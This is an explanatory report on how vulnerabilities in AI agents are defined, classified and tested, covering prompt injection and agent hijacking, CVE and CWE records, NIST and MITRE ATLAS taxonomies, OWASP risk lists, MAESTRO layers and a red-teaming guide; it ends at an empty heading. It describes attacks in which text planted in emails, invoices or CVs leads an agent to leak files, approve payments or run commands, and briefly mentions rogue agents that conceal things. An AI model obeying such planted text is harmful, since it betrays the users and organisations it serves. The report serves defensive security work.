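# Security testing and vulnerability scoring for AI agents

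## AI agents, and what counts as a vulnerability in one

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with some independence from its user. A tool here is any outside function the model can call, such as sending mail, running code or querying a database. If an attacker fools a chatbot, the result is a bad answer, and a person still has to read that answer and act on it before much happens. If an attacker fools an agent, the agent may send the mail itself. (Some US agency documents from autumn 2026 write "super intelligence (SI)" where others write AI. The two terms cover the same systems.)

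In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, asked the public how to secure AI agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new threats and that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. The idea of a vulnerability is one that needs adapting.

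### The parts of an agent

CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. The scaffolding is ordinary code that assembles the text the model reads, passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries also list external data sources, memory, planning workflows and privileges, meaning the agent's rights to use particular systems and accounts. Some agents also create sub-agents and give them parts of the job.

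Suppose an office manager asks an agent to find a supplier's latest invoice, check it against the contract and pay it. The scaffolding adds this request to the developer's standing instructions, which might include a spending limit, and sends the whole text to the model. The model can't search the inbox itself, so it first writes a request for the mail tool. The scaffolding runs the search and returns the text of the matching emails as further input. The model reads the invoice, calls another tool to open the contract, and compares the figures or hands the comparison to a sub-agent. It may look up the budget code the manager used last month in its memory, which holds notes from earlier sessions. Then it calls the payment tool. Depending on its permissions, the agent either moves the money or leaves a draft for the manager to approve.

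Somebody outside the company wrote that invoice, and their words entered the model's input next to the manager's.

### Prompt injection and agent hijacking

Prompt injection is feeding a model text that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types that text into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the system and plants the text in something the system will read later.

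*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's CAISI, describes indirect prompt injection, which CAISI also calls agent hijacking. Agents increasingly work with data from emails, websites and code repositories. An attacker inserts malicious instructions into that data to try to make the agent do something harmful, such as send out the user's private data or download and run malicious code.

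Prompt injection does not require an elaborate agent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score each CV against the job requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. If the model follows that line, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction.

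Microsoft (2025) distinguishes the technique of indirect prompt injection from the security impacts it can lead to. Theft of a user's data is among the most widely demonstrated of these. People often call the technique itself a vulnerability, but whether that is correct depends on how "vulnerability" is defined.

### Weakness, vulnerability, threat, severity and risk

A flaw in Amazon's Kiro Web shows how five commonly confused terms differ. Kiro Web gives subscribers a hosted development environment where coding agents work. In November 2026 Amazon published a record of the flaw, CVE-2026-136267. If an agent repeated certain crafted content to its user, an outsider could run commands in that user's environment. The record links the flaw to agents running specific models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

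A *weakness* is a general type of flaw. MITRE's *About CWE*, which introduces the public Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogue, defines it as a condition in a component that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. Amazon's record cites two weaknesses. The first is the familiar one in which outside input ends up inside an operating-system command. The second is CWE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, in which a product builds prompts from outside data so that the model cannot distinguish the data from the developer's instructions.

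A *vulnerability* is a particular flaw in a particular product. The CVE Program assigns ID numbers to public vulnerabilities, and its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, causing harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions that let someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". Kiro Web had such a flaw until 30 October 2026.

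The *threat* is whoever or whatever might exploit the flaw. In this case, it is a remote outsider with no account who gets crafted content to the agent. One definition in NIST's glossary describes a vulnerability as a condition that enables a threat event to occur.

*Severity* combines how harmful it would be to exploit a vulnerability with how easy that would be. Amazon rated this flaw 8.8 out of 10 on version 3.1 of CVSS, the general severity score for software, and 7.5 on version 4.0.

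*Risk* depends on the organisation. A company that never used Kiro Web had none from this flaw, and a subscriber whose agent ran on an unaffected model had far less than one whose agent ran on GLM-5. Amazon then repaired the service without any action by customers, which reduced every customer's risk but did not change the severity scores. Ray Carney of the security company Tenable likewise said at a July 2026 forum that a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but is not enough by itself for an organisation to decide whether to fix that one first, according to notes published by the CVE Program (2026).

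Penetration tests, red teaming and test suites are also distinct. A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into one system, ending in a report of findings. In red teaming, people act as the adversary and keep inventing new attacks, as more than 400 participants did against 13 models in the competition that CAISI helped to analyse. A test suite is a fixed set of tasks and attacks with automatic scoring, which testers can run on many systems.

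### Three ways agents strain the definition

With most software bugs, a given input either always triggers the flaw or never does. But CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* points out that a language model's output varies from attempt to attempt, so an agent given exactly the same task twice may produce two different results. An attacker who can easily retry will therefore tend to succeed eventually. One failed attack shows little, and a developer who replays an old attack after a repair and sees it fail has not yet shown that the repair works. A flaw that an attacker can exploit one time in fifty still meets the CVE definition, but testers have to estimate whether it is present instead of demonstrating it as they would an ordinary bug.

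Current agents also generally have to combine the developer's trusted instructions with data such as emails, files and web pages in a single input. CAISI groups hijacking with many earlier attacks on systems that fail to keep instructions and data separate. The best known is SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which pass the user's text in a form that the database can never interpret as a command.

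David C argues that language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. A model predicts the next token (a small chunk of text) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks which parts are instructions. Developers can train a model to prioritize genuine instructions, or label the data for it. Both make attacks harder, but neither guarantees that the model will keep instructions and data separate, so the problem may never have a complete fix. This makes it hard to catalogue as a vulnerability, because the CVE Program tells its assigners to count flaws partly by whether developers can fix each one independently.

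The harm depends on what the agent has permission to do. David C judges the impact of prompt injection by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement case in which an organisation gives an agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's rights, which are enough to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy", meaning a program with high privileges that acts on behalf of someone with low ones. If the agent had only been able to read contracts, the compromised tool would still have exposed some documents, but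 the attacker could not have used it to approve payments.

### Where the flaw lies

If anyone can mislead a model with planted text, is the vulnerability in the model, is it in the application that gave the model tools, or is there no vulnerability until harm is possible?

The argument for blaming the model is that the model is the part that gets fooled. The competition data support this. CAISI reports that certain families of attack worked across different models and scenarios, possibly because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. If an attack still works when the application changes, the application is unlikely to be the cause. The Kiro Web record also supports blaming the model, because the flaw depended on which model the agent ran while the application stayed the same. Better models also help. Participants found far more successful attacks against some of the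 13 models than against others, although every model was successfully attacked at least once.

Most of the people who assign CVE numbers place the vulnerability in the software around the model, not in the model itself. The fullest statement of their view is NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, which proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether an ID for this particular model would help users fix something or only record an attack that works on all models. NVIDIA's answer to both questions is almost always no. NVIDIA argues that a model responding to a hostile prompt is doing what it does with every prompt, and that the fault lies with the application that exposed it without controls. It allows one exception, for a model whose training data someone has deliberately poisoned to implant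 a backdoor, because the compromised weights are a discrete thing that a catalogue can track.

Current practice is largely consistent with this. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) describes a flaw in Kiro IDE, the desktop relative of Kiro Web, in which crafted instructions could lead the agent to write to sensitive files and so let an outsider run commands. AWS located the flaw in the file-writing tool, which had too few limits on where it could write, and fixed it in version 0.11. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that its AI working group told the board that most issues arise in applications of models and not in the models. OpenAI (2025) generally assigns IDs to flaws in software it distributes, but not to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules) or other model behaviour. That policy suits a company that sells models, but security vendors with no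 such stake lean the same way. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that several companies that answered CAISI's request, including CrowdStrike and Elastic, consider defences inside the model insufficient.

NVIDIA's argument is weak, though, where it compares the model to a database under SQL injection, in which the database works as designed and the careless application is at fault. It is fair to blame the application developer in that case, because databases offer a way to keep data and commands apart. Models offer no such separation, as David C stresses, so a developer who builds on one can limit the damage but cannot write the equivalent of a parameterised query. In its second question, NVIDIA also assumes that models are much alike in this respect, but the competition results and the Kiro Web record both suggest that they differ.

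The remaining answer is that a weakness counts as a vulnerability only once it can cause harm. The CVE Program's rules come close to this view. Under them, conditions that lead to no security impact should not count as vulnerabilities. An attack that evades a detector generally should not count either, unless the product explicitly claims to catch that pattern. On this view, a model that can be misled by planted text has no vulnerability until someone connects it to, say, a mailbox. *Vulnerability*, by CERT/CC, a long-established centre for coordinating the disclosure of software flaws, lists "unexpected interactions between systems" among the causes of vulnerabilities, which supports the idea that a combination can be at fault.

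An agent without powerful tools can still have vulnerabilities. What matters is whether an attacker can cause an impact, and tools are only the most common way to do that. The CV-screening system only produces a score, but a candidate who can dictate that score has broken a policy. The policy is too obvious for an employer to write down, but the CVE definition includes implicit policies.

Distinguishing weaknesses from vulnerabilities eases much of the dispute. According to CWE, its prompt-injection weakness can enter a product through design, integration, configuration or training. A model can therefore have the weakness, while the vulnerability belongs to the product that connects the model to something worth attacking. This reading fits the CVE definition best and identifies who can ship a fix. It also explains why such fixes are narrow. The new limits on Kiro IDE's file-writing tool closed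 one route to harm but left the model as easy to mislead as before, so another tool with loose limits could cause the same problem again under a new CVE number.

Permissions that the customer chooses are harder to classify. Under the CVE Program rules, an insecure default setting should count as a vulnerability, but a well-documented change to the defaults by an authorised user should not. An agent that ships with full payment rights switched on could therefore receive a CVE number. If the office manager switches on the same rights by following the manual, a forged invoice could cause the same loss, but the CVE catalogue might have no entry for it.

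## How vulnerabilities in agents are classified

A CVE record describes one flaw in one product. Working out which kinds of flaw are common, or which to test for first, requires grouping them, and several organisations have published ways to do this for AI systems. Their lists share a lot of vocabulary but mostly don't compete, because they sort by different criteria.

Suppose text planted in an email makes a company's agent send a private file to an outsider. A developer could classify this by its underlying weakness, which is that the software's prompt didn't let the model tell the email apart from its instructions. Someone who studies attackers would classify it by technique, as indirect prompt injection. A manager with a security budget might care only that confidential data leaked, and would classify it by that risk. Whoever repairs the system will also want to know which part failed.

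### Weaknesses: the CWE catalogue

MITRE's CWE catalogue sorts weaknesses by what is wrong with the product. Its closest entry for prompt injection is *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, which Amazon cited for Kiro Web. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model inside most agents.) The entry covers how a product builds its prompts from outside data, and it applies whether an attacker types that data or leaves it in an email for the agent to find. This suits developers, who can look for the weakness in a design before anyone has attacked it.

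However, the definition covers only the prompt, and the harm comes later. Amazon cited a second weakness to account for how an outsider could run commands in Kiro Web. The email case also needs a second entry to explain why an agent that reads strangers' mail was allowed to open private files and send them out, since the prompting weakness explains only why the model obeyed a stranger.

A bigger limitation is that, if David C is right that language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data, the entry applies to some degree to nearly every agent that reads outside text. An agent that follows planted text half the time gets the same label as one that follows it one time in a thousand. Developers can learn from the label what to worry about, but customers can't use it to tell a well-defended product from a poorly defended one.

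### Techniques: NIST's taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS

NIST's current taxonomy of attacks is draft SP 2400-102, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Hamin and four co-authors (2026), which NIST published on 9 November 2026 and opened for comment until 18 December. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. The taxonomy is a hierarchy that classifies attacks by the type of machine-learning method, the stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge.

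In the email case, the method is a generative language model, and the stage is deployment because the agent was already in use. The attacker's goal is to obtain private information. The only capability they need is putting text where the agent will read it, and knowing the company's email address is enough for that. They may need little knowledge beyond the fact that an agent reads the inbox.

These distinctions matter most when two attacks look the same to the victim. An attacker might make the agent leak the same file by having poisoned the model's training data months earlier. That attacker would have needed access to the training data, and filtering the company's email would have done little to stop them.

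The draft also contains two indexes, a general one for attacks on AI systems and a new one for attacks on agents. NIST (2026) says that they help readers navigate the document and allow "fine-grain referencing". The indexes may become the most used part of the draft. The previous edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), was the first to have an index. Vassilev said in a presentation that it was added partly because exact references to each attack and mitigation could make the standard easier for organisations to adopt and let companies build products that check compliance with it. A test report that cites an index entry is also harder to misread than one that says the tester "tried prompt injection".

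Vassilev listed agents as one of several generative-AI topics that NIST updated in 2025, while the new draft focuses on them. The draft is still open for comment, so its labels may change.

MITRE's ATLAS, the other main catalogue of techniques, is a knowledge base of what attackers do to AI systems. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) describes it as a more focused companion to ATT&CK, MITRE's broader framework for attacks on computer systems. Its two main levels are tactics and techniques, which Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* describes as the "why" and the "how". A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, such as getting data out, and a technique is a specific method of achieving it. Sub-techniques are variants of a method. ATLAS also lists mitigations and includes case studies that describe real attacks as a series of techniques.

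MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in version 5.0.0. That version also gave each technique a maturity grade, which records how strong the evidence is that the technique gets used. "Feasible", for instance, means that someone has shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting. Most lists of AI risks lack this distinction, though a security team with limited time has good reason to treat a laboratory result differently from an attack criminals already use.

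ATLAS has been growing quickly because of agents. In autumn 2025, Zenity, an agent security company, worked with MITRE to add the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques aimed at agents. By Vectra AI's count, ATLAS had 84 techniques by that November, up from 66 in version 5.0.0, and it grew again in February 2026. If a company's incident reports include more ATLAS techniques this year than last, part of the increase may come from the catalogue's growth.

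ATLAS is good at describing an attack as a sequence of steps, which a single label such as "prompt injection" would hide. In early 2026, MITRE (2026) investigated attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can carry out tasks without continuous human oversight. The team mapped the attacks to ATLAS and charted how each step led to the next to find "chokepoint" techniques that attackers depend on. A defender who blocks one of these techniques may stop several attacks at once.

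Testers can also use a catalogue of techniques directly. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) describes a project in which a team wrote scenarios that emulate attacks, beginning with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and built the supporting code so that testers can swap in different models. But a technique's presence in ATLAS is not evidence that a given product is vulnerable to it or that an attack would have serious effects, because both depend on the product.

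### Risks: two OWASP lists for agents

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation best known for its top-ten lists of security problems. It published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 10 December 2025. According to OWASP (2025), the list followed more than a year of research and drew on over 100 security researchers and other contributors.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by project leaders Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, says that the entries were designed in response to incidents. Under Agent Goal Hijack, for example, it cites EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts turned an AI assistant into a tool for stealing data. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* likewise describes the list as the product of real incidents rather than theory. That is a little overstated, going by the leaders' announcement, which names an incident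 for six of the ten entries. It describes the other four (privilege abuse, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and the exploitation of human trust) in general terms.

OWASP has a second list of ten, the "core risks" that its severity score for agents, AIVSS, is meant to cover. The list opens the document that proposes AIVSS. In an appendix to version 0.8 of that document, OWASP matches each Top 10 entry with one primary core risk and with others that overlap it. The numbers in the table are the core risks' positions in the AIVSS list.

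| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | What goes wrong | Primary AIVSS core risk | Overlapping core risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden instructions redirect the agent | 10. Agent Goal and Instruction Manipulation | 6, 7 |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | 1. Agentic AI Tool Misuse | 4, 7 |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts beyond its intended rights | 2. Agent Access Control Violation | 5, 9 |
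| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An attacker poisons a component the agent relies on | 8. Agent Supply Chain and Dependency Risk | 1, 4 |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run an attacker's code | 1. Agentic AI Tool Misuse | 2, 7 |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False material in memory alters later behaviour | 6. Agent Memory and Context Manipulation | 3, 10 |
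| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents | 4. Agent Orchestration and Multi-Agent Exploitation | 2, 5 |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One false signal spreads through automated systems | 3. Agent Cascading Failures | 4, 6 |
| ASI09 Human–Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident explanation persuades a person to approve harm | 5. Agent Identity Impersonation | 2, 10 |
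| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent conceals things or pursues its own course | 2. Agent Access Control Violation | 9, 10 |

Two core risks, Insecure Agent Critical Systems Interaction (number 7) and Agent Untraceability (number 9), are not the primary match for any entry. Some of the matches are loose. For example, impersonation is the closest AIVSS risk for an agent that uses a polished explanation to talk a manager into a bad decision, even though the agent hasn't impersonated anyone. OWASP explains that AIVSS has no category for rogue agents because it treats going rogue as a result of failures in access control, traceability and goal enforcement.

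OWASP attributes the mismatch to the lists' different purposes, saying that the Top 10 emphasises attackers' techniques and ways of failing, while AIVSS uses broader classes of vulnerability that suit scoring and governance. This explanation is correct but incomplete, because each list also sorts its entries by several criteria. Goal hijacking is an attacker's action, a cascading failure is a consequence that can follow from goal hijacking or an honest mistake, and a supply chain is a place where things go wrong. A single incident will therefore usually belong in several entries.

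The two lists largely agree, but this means very little because they aren't independent. OWASP states in the AIVSS document that the Top 10 is "largely based" on the AIVSS categories. Sotiropoulos and colleagues instead present the Top 10 as the outcome of their own publications since February 2025, including a taxonomy of agent threats, and mention AIVSS as one of the efforts that the Top 10 maps to. Whichever list came first, some of the same people worked on both. Michael Bargury, who co-leads AIVSS, sat on the Top 10's expert review board.

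The overlap in contributors extends beyond OWASP. Bargury is also chief technology officer of Zenity, which helped MITRE write its agent techniques, and Apostol Vassilev, first-named author of NIST's draft, served on the same review board as Bargury. This is not improper, since the field is small and shared reviewers help keep the vocabulary consistent. But if goal hijacking appears in every scheme, that is weaker evidence of its importance than if separate groups had each identified it from their own data.

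The order of the AIVSS list deserves even more caution. OWASP says it lists the core risks from most to least severe, as assessed by experts, with tool misuse first, cascading failures third and goal manipulation last. But in a December 2025 survey of contributors, reported in the same document, access control violations came first, closely followed by unsafe interaction with critical systems and goal manipulation. Cascading failures came near the bottom. According to OWASP, respondents' comments suggest that they ranked cascading failures low because they saw them as the result of earlier failures, not because they considered them harmless.

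The document calls this survey an "external validation signal", although the respondents had contributed to the framework. Their average ratings also differed little from one risk to another, by at most 31% of the scale. OWASP interprets this narrow spread as support for treating the ten risks as tightly connected. But contributors may instead have disagreed with each other and had their differences cancelled out by the averaging, which would make the order even less meaningful.

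### How OWASP ranked risks for language-model applications

OWASP has a third list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which is older than its lists for agents. It covers applications that use a language model as one component, while the agentic list covers cases where the model takes actions. The two overlap substantially. For the 2026 edition of the LLM list, published in August, OWASP checked opinion against incidents for the first time.

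OWASP (2026) mentions "thousands of real-world AI security incidents" in its announcement but doesn't say how much weight they had in the ranking. Invicti, a security vendor, gives the details in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article that quotes the report at length. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. A vote by practitioners made up three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents one-quarter. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) gives the same weights.

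| Entry (2026 name) | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive Agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply Chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden Context Exposure | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper Output Handling | 5 | 10 |

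Excessive Agency means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. It rose on the list, but less than Unbounded Consumption, in which an attacker runs up computing costs or exhausts a service. Invicti wrongly calls Excessive Agency's rise the biggest. Bargury, whom OWASP quotes in the announcement, says that expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly on Excessive Agency. It is also the entry closest to what his company, Zenity, sells protection against, so his view deserves slightly less weight. Steve Wilson, who co-led the project, argues that the hardest problems now lie outside the model. His view also deserves slightly less weight because, as Constantin points out, he is an executive at the security company Exabeam.

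The ranking depends mainly on the vote. Incidents can reorder entries that voters rated similarly, but they can't easily move an entry above one that voters rated much higher. Suppose OWASP had scored every entry from 0 to 1 on votes and again on incidents. An entry with a perfect vote score and no incidents would get 0.75. To overtake it, an entry with the maximum incident score would need a vote score above two-thirds, since 0.75 × ⅔ + 0.25 = 0.75.

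That helps explain how prompt injection kept first place. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP acknowledging that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP argues that because teams "fight injection hard", fewer clean exploits reach a public database, so the count understates the risk. Misinformation had the opposite gap, ranking near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents. Invicti takes this to mean that practitioners underestimate it.

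When a risk has few recorded incidents, OWASP concludes that the record understates it, and when a risk gets few votes, that the vote understates it. Both readings make the risk look larger. This may be a sensible bias for a security organisation, because overlooking a danger usually does more harm than overpreparing for one. But the argument that incidents are few because defences are strong could be made about any feared risk that rarely appears in the data, and a low count alone can't show whether people are successfully preventing attacks or overrating the risk. To find out, OWASP would need to measure how often people attempt prompt injection, or what happens to applications without defences.

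The two editions are also hard to compare because the method and the definitions changed. The 2025 ranking was not based on incident data, so some of the movement comes from the new method rather than from changes in the risks. System Prompt Leakage became Hidden Context Exposure, which Invicti says now includes tool descriptions, retrieved policy documents and anything else that the model receives but the user doesn't see. Prompt Injection now also covers instructions hidden in images, audio and video. Improper Output Handling, which concerns what other software does with a model's output, fell five places even though its definition got broader. That drop does not mean that unsafe outputs are half the problem they were.

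### Locating the flaw: MAESTRO

Unlike these lists, MAESTRO, a model from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, is organised around the parts of an agent. It divides an agent system into seven layers, and OWASP uses it in the AIVSS document to show where each core risk tends to arise.

In the agent that pays invoices, the foundation-model layer is the language model that reads the invoice. The data-operations layer holds training data, retrieval systems and memory, including the budget code the agent noted last month. The agent-framework layer is the planning and tool-calling logic, which makes up most of the scaffolding. The deployment and infrastructure layer is the servers or cloud accounts that everything runs on. The evaluation and observability layer covers logs and monitoring, so it is the layer to inspect if nobody noticed a forged invoice until after it was paid. The security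 and compliance layer cuts across all the others and contains identity checks and policies, such as a rule about who may approve a payment. The agent-ecosystem layer consists of outside tools, plugins and marketplaces, including the payment service.

A company can use the layers to assign work. Different people usually run its cloud servers and write the agent's planning logic, so a finding labeled with a layer is easier to send to the right team than one labeled "goal hijack".

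However, sorting risks by layer doesn't settle whether to blame the model or the application. OWASP places goal manipulation in the foundation-model layer, but most people who assign CVE numbers would attribute it to the software around the model. OWASP says that agent risks often cross layers and that its table shows where they concentrate. Four of the ten core risks appear in two layers each.

Nearly every layer could have prevented the loss in the email case. The model followed the planted text. The retrieval system passed on a stranger's words without marking them as untrusted. The framework didn't check an unusual request, company policy allowed the agent to send files to outside addresses, and the mail tool accepted any recipient. It may be more useful to ask which of these layers someone can reliably fix. The model is a poor candidate because, according to David C, prompt injection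 may never have a complete fix. OWASP's 2026 advice, as Infosecurity Magazine summarises it, is to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs can reach. A rule against the agent sending private files outside the company without approval would have stopped this leak, even though the model followed the planted text.

### One email in seven schemes

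The table shows where the email case falls in each scheme. Where a scheme doesn't already classify a case like this, the placement follows from the scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | Sorts by | Where the email case falls |
|---|---|---|
| CWE | Weakness | Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting, plus a separate weakness for the agent's excessive rights |
| NIST draft | Attack | Indirect prompt injection against a deployed system, with a breach of privacy as the goal |
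| MITRE ATLAS | Technique | At least two techniques, for getting the planted text to the model and for getting the file out |
| OWASP agentic Top 10 | Mostly risk | Agent Goal Hijack, Tool Misuse and arguably Identity and Privilege Abuse |
| AIVSS core risks | Mostly risk | Agent Goal and Instruction Manipulation, Agentic AI Tool Misuse and arguably Agent Access Control Violation |
| OWASP LLM Top 10 | Mostly risk | Prompt Injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure and Excessive Agency |
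| MAESTRO | Location | Several layers, from the foundation model to the agent ecosystem |

Different schemes can classify the same incident differently, and a good incident report can record several of their answers. Multiple answers within one scheme are the problem. In OWASP's LLM list, this email fits the entries ranked first, second and third, because planted text reached the agent, confidential data leaked, and the agent had permissions it didn't need.

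Two careful analysts could file the email case under different core risks even if both used OWASP's AIVSS document. Sotiropoulos and colleagues put EchoLeak, which closely resembles the email case, under Agent Goal Hijack. The AIVSS appendix links that entry to goal manipulation, memory manipulation and critical-systems interaction, but not to tool misuse. Earlier, however, the document defines tool misuse to include an attacker manipulating an agent into sending data out through a legitimate tool.

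Such choices can reverse a ranking. In a hypothetical set of 100 incidents, 40 are prompt injections that leaked private data. In another 35, data leaked without injection, perhaps because an employee typed it into a chatbot that later repeated it to someone else. The other 25 are injections that caused a different kind of harm.

- If analysts file each incident by how it began whenever an injection was involved, prompt injection leads by 65 to 35.
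- If they file by the result whenever data leaked, disclosure leads by 75 to 25.
- If they allow two labels, disclosure still leads, by 75 to 65, but the totals add up to 140 incidents when only 100 took place.

Both counts cover the same attacks, but an organisation would spend its money on resisting injection if it read the first and on guarding data if it read the second.

Another possible reason prompt injection is scarce in OWASP's 2026 data is that people file its consequences under other names. The incidents came from public vulnerability databases, and the organisations that write CVE records tend to describe a fault in the application. AWS, for example, traced the Kiro IDE flaw to a file-writing tool, so an analyst could reasonably count it as Excessive Agency even though the attack began with crafted instructions. OpenAI generally assigns no CVE numbers to model behaviour, so a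 prompt that misleads one of its models may leave no CVE record unless a product around the model was also at fault.

OWASP's explanation and this one can both be true. If OWASP counted its 6,639 incidents once by what started them and once by the harm they did, the difference between the counts would show how much of the gap comes from how incidents are classified. Until then, the low count for prompt injection is poor evidence that prompt injection is rare or that defences against it work.

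Translating between lists makes the distortion worse, because incidents spread evenly across one list can map unevenly onto another. Suppose a company has recorded ten incidents, one under each entry of the agentic Top 10, and wants to report them as AIVSS core risks. If it follows every link in the appendix, primary and overlapping, the ten incidents become 30. Access control violations come first with five, and supply-chain risk comes last with one. If the company uses only the primary matches, access control and tool misuse tie for first with two each, while untraceability and critical-systems interaction have none.

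OWASP's 2026 LLM report has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, CWE and AIVSS. Invicti calls the appendix the most immediately useful structural change in the document, and it probably is for finding related guidance. Someone who reads about Excessive Agency can look up the matching ATLAS techniques and learn how attackers exploit it. However, using the mapping to convert incident counts from one framework to another is unsafe unless the people counting classify every case on the same basis, such as the step that started the incident.

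Coverage claims have the same weakness. A tester hired to cover the LLM Top 10 could run the email attack once, confirm that it exfiltrated the file, and truthfully report covering three of the ten categories.

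## Penetration testing of an agent

A company whose agent pays invoices can hire a penetration tester to find out whether the agent would pay a forged one. Testers can reuse much of the method they have long used on websites, but testing an agent requires some decisions that testing a website doesn't.

The main published method for testing agents is the *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide*, which the Cloud Security Alliance produced with the OWASP AI Exchange and released on 28 May 2025. Huang (2025), the lead author, wrote it for testers experienced in attacking ordinary software. Huang calls the work red teaming, but the Guide also suits penetration tests.

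### The four phases

Huang divides an engagement into preparation, execution, analysis and reporting. In preparation, testers define scenarios, set up a protected environment and get their tools and scripts ready. For the invoice agent, they might build a copy of the system with a dummy payment service and an inbox of invented mail that includes one forged invoice. In execution, they run the tests step by step, record their observations as they go, and capture logs and metrics. In analysis, they decide which results are vulnerabilities, assess each one's possible impact and rank them by severity. In reporting, they write up each test in detail, propose fixes and summarise the findings for the client.

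A web-application test goes through much the same phases. Huang covers them in about half a page near the end and spends more than forty pages on the threats to test for, so the Guide is more useful for deciding what to try than for learning how to run an engagement. It is also inconsistent about scope, since the phases include ranking findings and developing fixes, but Huang's statement of scope excludes both risk prioritisation and mitigation. Testers therefore need a severity scale from another source.

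### The twelve threat categories

| Category | What the tester has to establish |
|---|---|
| 1. Agent Authorization and Control Hijacking | Whether an unauthorised party can command the agent, and whether the agent gives up temporary rights when a task ends |
| 2. Checker-Out-of-the-Loop | Whether the people or programs overseeing the agent get a warning in time and can still step in |
| 3. Agent Critical System Interaction | Whether the agent can cause unsafe actions in machinery or critical digital systems, and whether the failsafes work |
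| 4. Agent Goal and Instruction Manipulation | Whether the agent keeps to its task when someone alters its instructions or makes them ambiguous |
| 5. Agent Hallucination Exploitation | Whether an attacker can provoke false outputs, and whether the agent then acts on them |
| 6. Agent Impact Chain and Blast Radius | How far the damage spreads once an attacker controls one agent |
| 7. Agent Knowledge Base Poisoning | Whether the agent accepts false material from training data, outside sources or stored knowledge, and whether its operators can undo the change |
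| 8. Agent Memory and Context Manipulation | Whether the agent loses track of its security limits or leaks data from one session into another |
| 9. Agent Orchestration and Multi-Agent Exploitation | Whether agents check who is instructing them, and whether one can misuse another's rights |
| 10. Agent Resource and Service Exhaustion | Whether an attacker can overload the agent or run up its owner's bill |
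| 11. Agent Supply Chain and Dependency Attacks | Whether anyone would notice a tampered library, plugin or outside service |
| 12. Agent Untraceability | Whether investigators can trace every action to the person or system responsible |

Prompt injection has no category of its own, because Huang treats it as an existing technique that testers can adapt. As with OWASP's lists, one attack can fall into several categories, so a test plan has to specify attacks as well as categories.

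All twelve categories include at least one test of monitoring or logging. If the agent pays the forged invoice but an alert reaches the finance team in time to stop the transfer, a good report will record both that the agent failed and that the company lost nothing. Web testers sometimes measure detection too, but many clients only ask them whether they managed to break in.

Huang cautions that some of the procedures are emerging practice, not established standards, and that some may need tools that are still in development.

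### Scope, access and the assumed attacker

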